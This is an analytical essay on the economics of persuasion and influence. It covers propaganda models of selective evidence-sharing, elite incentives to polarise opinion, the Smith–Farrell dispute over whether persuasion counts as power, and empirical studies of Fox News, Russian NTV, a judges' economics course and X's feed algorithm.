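Some of the propagandist's influence comes from repetition. A policymaker may hear about a misleading study from the scientist who ran it, then count it again when the propagandist sends it. With ten patients in each study, she would need to hear from only nine scientists instead of sixteen if she recognised the repeats. Weatherall and colleagues also found that removing double counting weakened the propagandist.

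More research does not necessarily help the policymaker. If the number of scientists working on the question grows to fifty but she still hears from only ten, the propagandist has about thirteen misleading studies to send each round instead of five. A longer debate doesn't help either if the propagandist is winning, because each new round gives him more studies to send. In this model, time favours the truth only if policymakers hear enough of the evidence, whereas defenders of open debate usually expect time to favour the truth.

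The tobacco companies also funded their own research and published only the results they liked. This strategy works best with many tiny studies. With 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the roughly 450 in which the new treatment failed, making it look as if it never works. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the new treatment, so he would have nothing to publish. But selectively sharing independent scientists' results is cheaper and harder to detect, and Weatherall and colleagues often found it more effective, especially when many scientists were working on a hard problem.

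Even a well-meaning journalist can slow people's progress towards the truth. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who reported one study on each side in every round, much as American broadcasting rules once required for controversial subjects. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster, and often much more slowly, than when the journalist reported two studies at random.

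The model's weak point is its assumption that policymakers take every study at face value. A policymaker who knew that the propagandist passed on only unfavourable results, and how many studies there had been, could allow for the missing ones. This is harder in practice because propagandists often have scientific credentials or pass for scientists, and few people know how many studies exist. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could learn to discount filtered evidence, but warn that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can permanently divide a community.

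The model shows that selective sharing can keep the public wrong while scientists converge on the truth. It cannot show how much this tactic delayed action on smoking. Other causes may have contributed, since smoking was an established habit even among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave money to politicians. Position matters in the model because the propagandist can reach every policymaker, while each scientist may reach only a few. Sending a pamphlet to 200,000 people also costs much more than finding a convenient study.

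### Why persuasive messages are costly to find

A propagandist can easily choose which studies to publicise, because each study that favours his position helps him by itself. Finding facts that persuade only in combination is harder. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard*, treats this as the computational problem of deciding whether any selection from a list of true facts would raise a listener's belief in a claim above a chosen level.

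Choosing which facts to present is difficult because each fact can change what the others mean. If complaints about a town's water stopped in March, that suggests the water improved, until the listener learns that the company closed its complaints line that month. A persuader therefore cannot score each fact separately and use the best ones. In the worst case he has to consider combinations, and twenty facts can be combined in more than a million ways, forty in more than a trillion.

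Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but a quick method of finding one in every case would also give quick solutions to many other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

Wojtowicz's proof contains an error. It translates a known hard puzzle into a persuasion problem, but treats sets with no item common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The conclusion still holds, because set cover, a similar puzzle, can be translated correctly. The aim in set cover is to cover every item on a list with as few sets as possible. In the persuasion problem, the items are the listener's doubts, and each set is the doubts that one fact removes. Each fact also weakens one reason to believe the claim, so the persuader needs to remove all the doubts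 with as few facts as possible.

The result helps explain why law, politics and public relations employ so many skilled people. It also suggests why people accept arguments from others even when all the facts are public. A juror can judge a lawyer's account of the evidence much more easily than she can come up with a better one.

AI makes it cheaper to try out arguments, but in the worst case this helps persuaders only a little. If each attempt cost a thousandth as much, a persuader who had to try every combination of facts could handle only about ten more facts for the same money. In practice, the gain may be much larger, because persuaders seldom need the best possible argument. Wojtowicz also notes that some cases are easy, such as picking convenient results from a set of random samples. The tobacco companies used a similar tactic, so computational difficulty gives little protection against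 it.

### An evenly divided public as insurance

The cost of a campaign also depends on how many minds it must change. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, studies elites that can pay to shift public opinion, and assumes that the cost of persuasion rises faster than the share of the public whose views they change.

The simplest version has one elite. Circumstances determine which of two policies it wants at any time, and it needs the support of at least half the public to get its way. Suppose that shifting opinion costs the square of the number of percentage points moved. Overturning a 52 per cent majority then requires moving opinion 2 points, at a cost of 4, while overturning a 70 per cent majority requires moving it 20 points, at a cost of 400.

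An elite whose aims may change would therefore rather govern a public split 52 to 48 than one split 70 to 30, even if it currently agrees with the majority. Suppose it agrees with the 70 per cent today but has an even chance of wanting the opposite policy next year, and getting its way is worth 225. If opinion stays at 70, reversing it next year would cost more than 225, so the elite would give up. Its expected loss is half of 225, or 112.5.

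It could prepare by moving opinion some of the way now. The cheapest such plan moves opinion to about 63 per cent, which costs 44 immediately and leaves an even chance of paying another 178 next year. The expected total is 133, so doing nothing is better.

If persuasion costs half as much, the expected cost is 67 for preparing and 100 for waiting, because the elite would now be willing to pay 200 to reverse opinion if it had to. The elite therefore reduces support for a policy it still wants, in effect as insurance against a change in its own aims.

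Kunievsky proves that, over a long horizon, whenever a single elite intervenes, it moves opinion towards an even split, and if opinion reaches 50 per cent, it keeps it there. When persuasion is cheaper, the elite intervenes from more starting points and moves opinion faster. The elite need not be selfish, since a well-meaning government that expects to change course has the same incentive. Polarisation in this model means only that opinion is evenly divided, not that the public has become more hostile or extreme.

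The result changes if two elites with opposite aims take turns in office and only the one in office can shift opinion. An elite that leaves its favoured policy with 52 per cent support can expect its successor to spend 4 to overturn it. At 70 per cent, overturning the policy would cost the successor 400 and be worth only 225, so it leaves opinion alone. Each elite therefore has a reason to build a majority large enough to be safe, which in this example is 65 per cent, because moving opinion 15 points costs exactly 225.

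Suppose support is 60 per cent and there is a four in five chance that the elite in office will still want the same policy next time. Making the majority safe is then worth 180, which is four fifths of 225. The table shows what happens as persuasion gets cheaper.

| Persuasion cost, compared with the original | How far the rival would move opinion | Support needed to be safe | Cost of getting there from 60% | Does the elite pay? |
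|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points | 65% | 25 | Yes |
| A quarter | 30 points | 80% | 100 | Yes |
| A tenth | 47 points | 97% | 140 | Yes |
| A twentieth | 67 points | Impossible | – | No |

As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite in office at first builds larger majorities, because its rival can now overturn smaller ones. Once persuasion is cheap enough, no majority is safe, and trying to entrench opinion is pointless. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, opinion then moves to an even split, where whichever elite is in office can get its way cheaply. When persuasion is expensive, opinion often stays where it is.

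AI may also make it easier to predict which policy an elite will want. If a single elite is fairly sure that its present aims will last, it has less reason to keep the public divided in case those aims change. Better forecasting could then partly offset the effect of cheaper persuasion.

Kunievsky's model does not account for truth, so a false view costs as much to spread as a true one. In the selective-sharing model, by contrast, scientists' evidence moves opinion towards the truth on average. If true claims cost less to spread than false ones, perhaps because people can check them, Kunievsky's model overstates how freely an elite can choose what the public thinks.

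### Whether cheaper persuasion helps challengers

Cheaper persuasion should also help people without wealth or office. A tenants' group that cannot afford a public relations firm can ask an AI system to draft and test its arguments. If influence depends on money, cheaper persuasion might spread influence more widely.

Kunievsky's model partly supports this, because neither elite can lock the other out once the cost of persuasion falls below a certain level. But he assumes that both elites face the same costs and that each is certain to return to office. In his model, a group that never governs cannot shift opinion, however low that cost falls.

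Suppose instead that everyone can campaign at once, but with different budgets. If the cost of persuasion still rises with the square of the points moved, an incumbent who spends 100 moves opinion 10 points, and a challenger who spends 4 moves it back 2 points. If persuasion costs fall to a quarter, the same budgets move opinion 20 points and 4 points. The incumbent's net gain doubles from 8 points to 16, although costs fell equally for both. The challenger gains ground only if his costs fall much further than the incumbent's, or if the incumbent runs out of people he can persuade.

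The two sides' costs may well fall by different proportions, because a campaign has to be distributed as well as written. Suppose a campaign costs £90,000 to research and write and £10,000 to distribute, but a newspaper owner can distribute his own for nothing. The challenger pays £100,000 to the owner's £90,000, or about 11 per cent more. If AI cuts the cost of research and writing to £1,000, the challenger pays £11,000 and the owner £1,000. The challenger's campaign costs far less than before, but eleven times as much as the owner's.

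Cheaper messages help the challenger if being heard once is enough. A group with proof that a landlord falsified safety records may need only enough money to publish it, because other people can check the documents and repeat the story. The newspaper owner gains instead if success depends on being heard more often than the other side. This is more likely in arguments about values or distant forecasts, which no single document settles. In such cases, advantages in reputation, contacts and ownership matter more as messages become cheaper, roughly as Acemoglu and Johnson's argument would predict.

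Challengers can also gain if cheaper communication gives people more of the evidence. In the selective-sharing model, an AI system that accurately summarised all twenty studies would defeat the propagandist, but one that repeated the studies people mentioned most often would help him.

Groups without much power have sometimes changed the agenda. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of the campaign for AIDS research in the United States in *The Antidemocratic Turn of Technology, and How We Turn It Back*, adapted from their book. In the late 1980s there was very little research into treatment, and many people blamed patients for their illness. Activists led by the writers Larry Kramer and Edmund White publicised the patients' suffering, journalists and film-makers took up the cause, and campaigners organised to demand research. Politicians and some leading scientists resisted at first, but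 millions of dollars in research funding followed, and by the late 1990s there were drugs that slowed the disease.

The campaigners owed their success to more than cheap messages. With well-known writers, allies in the media and an organised movement, they built up some persuasion power of their own. But they started with little political support and changed public research priorities within about a decade, which would be hard to explain if existing influence always reinforced itself.

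## Whether persuading people is a form of power

The AIDS campaigners got what they wanted by changing people's minds, and according to Acemoglu and Johnson, so did the leaders of the technology industry. Noah Smith and Henry Farrell disagree about whether this kind of success is power. They are partly arguing about a word, but the word affects what people think should be done about it. Most people want limits on power, but feel that someone who loses a fair argument has little to complain about.

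### Smith's objection

In *Book review* (Noahpinion, February 2024), Smith quotes the definition of power in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* as the ability of a person or group to achieve their objectives. The book adds that if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith asks how anyone could discover that power was not the reason. By definition, whoever gets the loaf had the power, so the word just renames whatever caused the outcome.

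Smith also objects to grouping persuasion with slavery. The book's examples of power include slaveowners who profited from the cotton gin, medieval lords who took their peasants' surplus, and businesspeople who won the public over with articles and speeches. The slaveowners and lords relied on law and the threat of violence. Smith cannot see what anyone learns by grouping them with people who had "accidental success in a nonviolent marketplace of ideas". The reasons slaveowners profited from the cotton gin don't explain why free-market economics spread, and calling both power doesn't suggest a remedy for either.

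A month later, in the podcast *Acemoglu & Johnson Should Have Written About Technologies as Labor-Complementing or Labor-Substituting*, Smith and DeLong (2024) were uncomfortable with any use of "power" in economics beyond the ability to make credible threats of violence or theft. They held this view even though they also thought that billionaires who run dominant technology firms could not be trusted with the future of the economy.

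Economists usually define power more broadly. They say a monopolist has market power if it can raise prices, even if it threatens nobody. Lukes, in *Power and Economics*, complains that economists use such terms without thinking about what power is. Some economists welcomed the broader definition, and Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, calls the treatment of power and persuasion by far the most interesting contribution of Acemoglu and Johnson's book.

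### Farrell's reply

Farrell accepts that Smith can fairly ask how anyone would recognise power, and that it is very hard to prove that unequal influence caused a particular outcome. But unequal influence may still have an effect even when that effect is hard to isolate. He reads Acemoglu and Johnson as claiming that, on average, some kinds of people are systematically more likely to get their views heard.

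His example is Smith himself, whose newsletter has many subscribers and who, on average, changes more minds than a typical stranger arguing in the replies. Unknown people occasionally become very influential for a while, and famous people sometimes fail to spread an idea, but neither contradicts a claim about averages. Farrell suggests thinking of persuasion as a mixture of social influence and control over which subjects people discuss. He expects ideas to have great difficulty spreading if well-connected people dislike them. He also cites a study of judges who attended economics seminars paid for by conservative foundations.

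The claim about averages avoids the circularity in the loaf example. Saying that a woman lifted a piano because she was strong explains nothing if the only evidence of her strength is that she lifted the piano. Separate evidence, such as her winning a weightlifting contest the week before, makes it an explanation that could have turned out to be wrong. Similarly, researchers can measure people's audience, wealth or office first and then test whether these predict whose ideas catch on.

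### What Smith concedes

Farrell made much the same argument more bluntly in a second post in 2024, and returned to it in 2026 after Smith republished his review. Smith replied in August 2026 with *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, which repeats the charge of circularity. Smith says that by Farrell's definition, Smith himself has power because people like his arguments, and they like his arguments because he has power. Smith denies having any power. If he had it, he says, he could simply take readers' money, but he has to offer them something they think is worth paying for.

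Smith also quotes a passage in which Acemoglu and Johnson say that simple ideas with a good story behind them spread more easily, and that talent and luck matter too. So persuasiveness comes partly from the idea itself. By their definition, a blogger with no office or institution behind him would gain power by writing one convincing post. Smith thinks a definition with that result confuses two different things.

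But Smith concedes that people have power if their position lets them drown out everyone else, and that money makes a speaker louder. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen can buy a billboard in praise of techno-optimism, and most people who disagree with him cannot afford one. Smith thinks the book would have made a much stronger case if it had stuck to bought attention. He can even imagine rich people using their wealth to trick society into giving them more, then spending some of the gains to do it again. He leaves open whether this could really happen but thinks it is worth worrying about.

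The two men therefore agree about buying attention and drowning people out, but they still disagree about someone like Smith, whose readers came to him because they liked what he wrote.

### Did people just like the products?

Smith thinks that Americans embraced technology companies, and tolerated their founders' fortunes, because they liked the products. In his view, people didn't need to read an article to know that the iPhone was good. "It wasn't the marketplace of ideas; it was just the marketplace," he writes. He suspects that the broad definition of power serves to make consumers' choices look illegitimate. The review in Reason similarly argues that the book assumes ordinary people want whatever progressive intellectuals want them to want.

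iPhone sales are good evidence that people wanted iPhones, but much weaker evidence of what people think about privacy law or mergers, because people don't choose either one when they buy a phone. Smith himself believes that smartphones and social media together have broken many things about American society, although people bought the phones willingly. Acemoglu and Johnson mainly complain about who decides which technologies to develop and what rules apply to them, and the phones' popularity doesn't settle that.

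Profits from a popular product can also pay for influence on other subjects. Suppose a founder earns a billion pounds selling popular phones, then spends fifty million campaigning against a tax. Customers who freely bought his phones were not endorsing his opinion of the tax, and making good phones does not qualify him to judge it.

### People who were never persuaded

Smith writes that most people would think power involves coercion, and that changing someone's mind doesn't seem like power to him. This view is most plausible when the person who changes her mind is the only one affected. But in politics, people who have been persuaded can force a decision on people who have not.

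Two commenters on Farrell's post used the example of a lynching to argue about whether persuasion is a form of power. One thought the victim would certainly say that the orator who whipped up the mob had power. The other replied that the power lay in the mob, since no orator could easily have persuaded the same crowd to lynch a respectable white person. The orator did need a crowd willing to listen, but the victim could not avoid the harm by remaining unconvinced.

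The same thing happens peacefully. Suppose a water company wants a reservoir that will flood the homes of 40 people in a village of 100. It campaigns, and the other 60 vote in favour. The company has coerced nobody, and the 60 made up their own minds, yet the law will force 40 people to move. Smith could reasonably say that the power belongs to the majority. But even if the company's campaign isn't power, the 40 have good reason to care whether they had as much chance as the company to reach the other 60.

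### Three claims that need different evidence

The dispute is easier to judge if we separate three factual claims: that influence is unequal, that the inequality is unrelated to the merit of the ideas, and that it perpetuates itself. Evidence for one claim may not support another.

The claim that influence is unequal is the easiest to establish. It holds if a person's audience, wealth or job helps predict how many people will take up their next idea. Hardly anyone denies this, and Smith does not argue against it. Farrell's comparison between Smith and a stranger in the replies supports only this claim.

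How many minds a writer changes depends on both the size of the audience and the share of readers persuaded. Suppose a newsletter has 400,000 readers and a post changes the minds of one in a thousand, while a stranger with 200 readers persuades one in fifty. The stranger is twenty times as persuasive per reader, but changes 4 minds while the newsletter changes 400. If the newsletter's readers already agreed with everything in the post, it would change none. Subscriber counts don't show how many readers changed their minds, so researchers would have to ask readers what they think before and after reading.

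Smith and Farrell disagree mainly about merit. Smith may have more readers than a stranger because he writes better. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen readers the same article under a famous name or an unknown one, or by paying to promote a random half of a set of articles. If neither the name nor the promotion made any difference, that would be strong evidence against the claim that readership depends on more than merit.

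A famous name can also be legitimate evidence, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a famous economist and an unknown one have each been right in 70 per cent of their yes-or-no forecasts. An undecided reader should then be 70 per cent confident in a forecast from either. If she is 85 per cent confident in the famous economist's forecast and 60 per cent confident in the unknown one's, the gap of 25 points comes from fame. If their records were 85 and 60 per cent, the same gap would be justified. To show that fame itself persuades people, researchers therefore have to show that famous people are more persuasive than their records justify.

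In its extreme form, the claim is that merit counts for nothing. That would be false if good arguments regularly did better than bad ones from the same speaker. Acemoglu and Johnson do not hold the extreme form, because they say that talent and the qualities of an idea matter. They need only the moderate claim that position gives some people an advantage their ideas have not earned. Smith accepts this claim when the attention is bought with money.

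Persuasion can also succeed through luck, which is neither merit nor an advantage of position. Luck in one campaign should not make the next more likely to succeed. If technology leaders won the public over in the 1990s only because they had the right idea at the right time, their later campaigns on other subjects should do no better than anyone else's. If they kept winning with ideas of ordinary quality, luck would be a poor explanation.

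The claim that unequal influence perpetuates itself is the hardest to test. Showing that the same people stay influential is not enough, because a gifted writer may lead opinion for thirty years just by remaining gifted. A better test would look at people who gained influence by accident, perhaps by comparing someone who inherits a newspaper with someone who inherits other property of the same value. Evidence that the newspaper owner's extra influence grew and brought further wealth would support the claim, while evidence that it faded within a few years would count against it.

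Smith's snowball could grow or shrink, like the tycoon's lead over a rival. If an industry funds each new campaign only from its earlier winnings, the snowball grows only while each pound spent wins back more than a pound. The return would probably fall eventually, because the people who are still unpersuaded are harder to win over. The industry's advantage would then stop growing, although it need not disappear. Neither Smith nor Farrell estimates the return.

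### Credibility as capital

In a footnote, Smith suggests a change that would make Farrell's concept testable, though he doubts it would be worth much. People could build up credibility by making good arguments and use it up by making bad ones, which others would accept on faith for a while. CBS, for example, used up some of its credibility on the forged documents of 2004.

Credibility of this kind differs from Acemoglu and Johnson's persuasion power, which grows with use. Someone who kept misleading the public would eventually lose their credibility. Smith's idea would be wrong if people who made bad arguments kept their audience's trust.

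How long a commentator's credibility lasts depends on how often readers notice bad arguments, because they mistake the ones they miss for sound ones. Suppose a sound argument adds 1 point of credibility, as does a bad argument that readers miss, while a bad argument that they notice subtracts 20 points.

| Bad arguments that readers notice | Average change in credibility per bad argument | Sound arguments needed to make up for it |
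|---|---|---|
| All | −20 | 20 |
| Half | −9.5 | 9.5 |
| One in ten | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| One in fifty | +0.6 | None |

If readers notice fewer than about one bad argument in 21, the commentator gains credibility by misleading them. Credibility then perpetuates itself much as persuasion power does. So which of the two accounts fits better may depend on the subject. Readers soon find out that a football pundit predicted the wrong winner, but they may never know for sure what a tax cut did to economic growth.

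People can also acquire credibility without earning it. Someone who buys a respected newspaper gets the trust that its reporters built up, and can use it to persuade readers without ever having made a good argument. Influence bought this way is harder to recognise than a billboard.

### The backlash against AI

Fear of AI and its data centres has produced a grassroots backlash, and Smith ends by predicting that no amount of technology companies' money will stop it. He expects the US government to partly nationalise the big AI companies. He thinks this will vindicate Farrell's policies but prove his worldview wrong. It would also be a victory for Acemoglu and Johnson, even though, according to Smith, few people read their book.

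If he is right, it will be hard to maintain that money decides every contest over opinion, or that the technology industry's influence must go on growing. But the outcome would do little to weaken Farrell's claim, which is about averages and would have to be tested across many disputes. If the better-funded side won 70 of 100 otherwise similar disputes, the backlash against AI could be one of the other 30. If it won only 50, funding would seem to bring no advantage. Even then, the comparison could understate the effect of money, because an industry may spend most when it expects to lose.

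Smith also says that American intellectuals turned against technology companies after 2016, while Democratic voters' view of those companies remained broadly positive. Professors and newspaper columnists are well connected too, so their failure to persuade those voters counts against Farrell's expectation about which ideas can spread. Farrell could answer that the technology industry's leaders are even better connected, but he would need to say in advance whose connections count. Otherwise, he could explain any result by finding an influential person on the winning side.

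Acemoglu and Johnson face a similar difficulty. They think the influence of technology's leaders will keep growing unless other groups have enough power to counteract it, so they could attribute a successful backlash to those groups. But if they always infer that the winning side had more power, Smith's charge of circularity is correct. They can avoid it by measuring each side's money, members and media access beforehand and predicting the result.

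## How far money and media ownership move opinion

Farrell's claim that some people are better placed than others to change minds can be tested when chance determines who gets an audience. Comparing a partisan channel's viewers with everyone else proves little about the channel's influence, because people tend to choose channels they already agree with. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which something unrelated to people's opinions, such as a cable company's timetable or a random draw, determined what they saw or heard.

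### The persuasion rate

These studies measure different outcomes, from votes to court rulings, so economists often convert the results into a persuasion rate. This is the share of people a message persuades, among those who received it and did not already agree with it.

Imagine two similar towns with 1,000 voters each, 450 of whom would support a certain party anyway. One town gets a television channel that favours the party, and 200 people watch it. The party then wins 461 votes there and 450 in the other town. The channel has moved the result by only 1.1 percentage points. But if its viewers resemble their neighbours, only 110 of them did not already support the party, and it won over 11 of those, or 10 per cent. In general:

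persuasion rate = change in support ÷ (share of people reached × share not already convinced)

The rate depends heavily on the estimated audience size, which is often the least certain number. It also doesn't account for how long people were exposed to the message or how long its effect lasted.

### The arrival of Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996. Cable companies had room for a limited number of channels and signed agreements with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns got the channel in different years. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had Fox News by 2000 than in towns that did not. The two groups of towns had similar voting trends before the channel existed.

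DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the gain at about 200,000 votes nationwide and thought it had probably decided the election, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida. Republican candidates for the Senate also gained, by about 0.7 points, although Fox News covered few of their races. The channel therefore seems to have changed general political views, not just opinions of Bush. It also raised turnout, especially in Democratic districts, so some of the new Republican votes came from people who would not otherwise have voted.

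The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as optimists about competition would expect. But it was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000, and it should have faded if viewers had only needed time to recognise the channel's slant and allow for it.

The persuasion rate was between 3 and 8 per cent if the audience includes everyone who said they had watched Fox News in the past week, and between 11 and 28 per cent if it includes only people whose viewing diaries recorded at least half an hour. The number of extra votes is the same in both calculations, but the second divides it by far fewer viewers.

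The main doubt is about which towns had Fox News. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, checked the records against better data and found that nearly 40 per cent of the towns counted as lacking Fox News on cable actually had it. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but correcting them lowered the estimate to 0.26 to 0.36 points. An effect remains, but the lower end of the original range now looks more plausible than the upper end.

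### A channel's place in the list

By 2008 nearly every cable system carried Fox News, so economists could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. People watch a channel more if it comes early in the list, and cable companies often gave new channels whatever numbers were free. Moving Fox News earlier in the list by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between places, added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week. That extra viewing raised the Republican presidential vote share by 0.3 points among the people it affected.

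Fox News's cable channel number in an area did not predict how the area had voted in 1996. Nor did it predict how much local satellite subscribers, who had a different channel list, watched Fox News. These results suggest that cable companies did not give Fox News better numbers in conservative areas.

An average increase of two and a half minutes of viewing a week could still change some votes, because a few people may account for most of it. If one person in fifty watched an extra two hours a week and nobody else changed their habits, the average would rise by about the same amount.

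This study also bears on the dispute between Smith and Farrell about merit. Fox News broadcasts the same programmes whether it is channel 25 or channel 65, so the extra votes came from the channel being easier to find, not from the quality of its arguments.

Estimating the influence of Fox News as a whole requires much more extrapolation. Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which viewers prefer channels that share their ideology, and watching a channel then moves them towards its ideology. In the model, removing Fox News would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grows because the channel gained viewers and became more conservative.

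The later figures extrapolate from the effect of a few minutes' viewing to the effect of an entire channel. Yurukoglu himself warned of "a non-trivial amount of uncertainty" and said the estimates were higher than he would have guessed, according to the Benton Institute's *A New study shows that Fox News is more powerful*. The same method gave an imprecise estimate of zero for MSNBC, a more liberal channel, so the result may not apply to every partisan channel.

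The model also suggests that Fox News would have attracted the most viewers with a much more centrist slant than it had. This looks like supply-side distortion, since a channel that cared only about ratings would have moved towards the centre. But the managers may have misjudged their audience, or the model's estimate may be wrong. Newspapers seem to differ, since Gentzkow and Shapiro had earlier found that an owner's party had little to do with a paper's slant. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news could influence elections substantially more if one company owned all the channels.

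### Independent television in Russia

A dissenting channel may have a larger effect where viewers have fewer alternatives. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. NTV's signal reached about three quarters of the population, and they compared areas that could receive it with areas that could not. They found that the channel reduced the governing party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

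These effects are more than ten times as large as those of Fox News in 2000. One likely reason is that American viewers already had several competing news channels, whereas NTV reported things that no other national channel in Russia would. The governing party was also only a few months old, so few voters had probably formed a settled loyalty to it. The main doubt is whether areas that could receive NTV differed from other areas in ways the researchers could not measure.

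The result helps explain why governments try to capture television stations. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over NTV in 2001.

### Judges and the economics course

From 1976 to 1998 the legal scholar Henry Manne ran an economics course for American federal judges, who might be expected to be harder to sway than television viewers because they weigh arguments for a living. The course lasted at least two weeks and included lectures by Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Businesses and conservative foundations provided much of the money, and the organisers paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel. Manne recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, with an emphasis on antitrust law, and receiving it from all of them. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

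The course had more applicants than places for much of this period and admitted them in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared judges who had just attended with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so the two groups faced similar cases.

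After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was smaller and statistically insignificant for drug crimes, which fits the course content, since Friedman used to open his lectures by arguing for legalising recreational drugs.

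The persuasion rate is based on a separate measure, how often judges voted conservatively in economic cases. On the most cautious estimate, this rose from 46 to 51 per cent after the course. Since 54 per cent of attendees' votes were not conservative beforehand, the persuasion rate is 5 ÷ 54, or about 9 per cent. The margin of error for the 5-point rise includes zero. Another estimate, covering only the first few years after the course, shows a 30-point rise but is based on only 800 votes.

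The size of the effect on votes against agencies is also doubtful. Across the whole dataset, judges voted against these agencies 87 per cent of the time, so a rise of 16 points from that average is impossible. Judges who attended started somewhat lower, but a 16-point rise would still mean they voted against the agencies almost every time. In some versions of the analysis, judges had begun to turn against the agencies before they attended. Ash and colleagues find no such trend in other versions, but they cannot rule out that some judges applied because their views were already changing. The evidence that the course moved judges in a conservative direction is therefore stronger than the evidence on how far it moved them.

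### Whether the judges persuaded their colleagues

Farrell cited this research against Smith in 2024, partly because it seemed to show influence spreading from the judges who took the course to the judges they worked with. An early draft by Ash and colleagues had reported "extensive spillovers". Judges who had never taken the course seemed to use more economic language in their opinions after sitting on a panel with someone who had.

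The final version no longer supports this. Ash and coauthors found little evidence that judges changed as more of their colleagues took the course, and no effects within three-judge panels.

The course could still affect people who never attended, because appeal rulings bind later courts, and judges can follow a precedent without being persuaded by it. Judges who had taken the course wrote the lead opinion in 28,720 appeal cases between 1976 and 2005, and later appeal rulings cited those opinions more than 300,000 times.

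### What the donors bought

Smith could accept the whole study and say the judges just heard good arguments. Robert Carter, a judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he said the course had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against its benefits. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal member of the Supreme Court, praised the teaching too.

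Ash and colleagues suggest that economics persuaded judges because the academics who lectured to them have reputations to protect and cannot easily hide what their analysis finds. They compare these lecturers to the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, who chooses the investigation but must report its results. A judge can reasonably learn from such a person even if she knows which side he favours.

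On this account, the donors paid for judges to spend two weeks on one way of thinking about law, and did not need to buy any conclusions. No comparison group took a similar course on, say, the case for labour regulation, so the study cannot separate the merit of the economists' ideas from the advantage of having someone pay for them to be heard. The organisers also kept sending the judges material and inviting them to events, so some of the effect may come from the contacts the judges made.

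### Why switching off an algorithm may show nothing

A social media company's algorithm decides which posts most users see first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the platform. For about seven weeks, they paid a randomly chosen half to use the algorithmic feed and the other half to use a chronological feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

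The results depended on which feed people had used before. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for priorities that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
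| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

The change in opinion about the Trump investigations implies a persuasion rate of about 7 per cent, assuming everyone kept to their assigned feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed changed none of these opinions.

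The algorithm showed people about 20 per cent more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. It also led its new users to follow more conservative activists. Those activists' posts would still appear in a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not undo its effect.

This may explain a well-known null result about social media. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Because these people had already used the algorithmic feed, the experiment is much weaker evidence about how the algorithm affected them when they first encountered it than about the effect of turning it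 off for a while.

Taking people off a platform altogether also removes the accounts they follow. When researchers paid people to leave Facebook in 2018, their political polarisation fell. In a similar experiment in 2020, people who left reported fewer votes for Trump, net of votes for his opponent, but the difference missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The main weakness of Gauthier and colleagues' comparison is that they did not choose who started with which feed. Only 24 per cent of participants, about 1,200 people, had chosen the chronological feed before the study, and such people may react differently to the algorithm for reasons that a survey doesn't capture. The change in opinion was also concentrated among Republicans and independents, and the study covers one platform in one summer.

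The experiment also doesn't show that Musk arranged the slant. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. An owner can influence opinion through an algorithm designed only to hold attention, but an owner who wanted to change opinion could adjust the same algorithm without users noticing.

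### Single messages

Most political spending buys briefer exposure, such as an advertisement or a telephone call. The table compares persuasion rates for different kinds of influence. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated the rates for the newspaper, the advertisement and canvassing from other researchers' experiments.

| Influence | What researchers measured | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News on local cable, 2000 | Republican vote | 3–8%, using the wider audience |
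| Economics course for judges | Conservative votes in economic cases | 9% |
| X's algorithm, 2023 | Opinion of the Trump investigations | 7% |
| Free subscription to the *Washington Post*, 2005 | Democratic vote | 11% |
| One 30-second political advertisement, seen in a laboratory | Stated support for the party that sponsored it | 8% |
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout | 26% |

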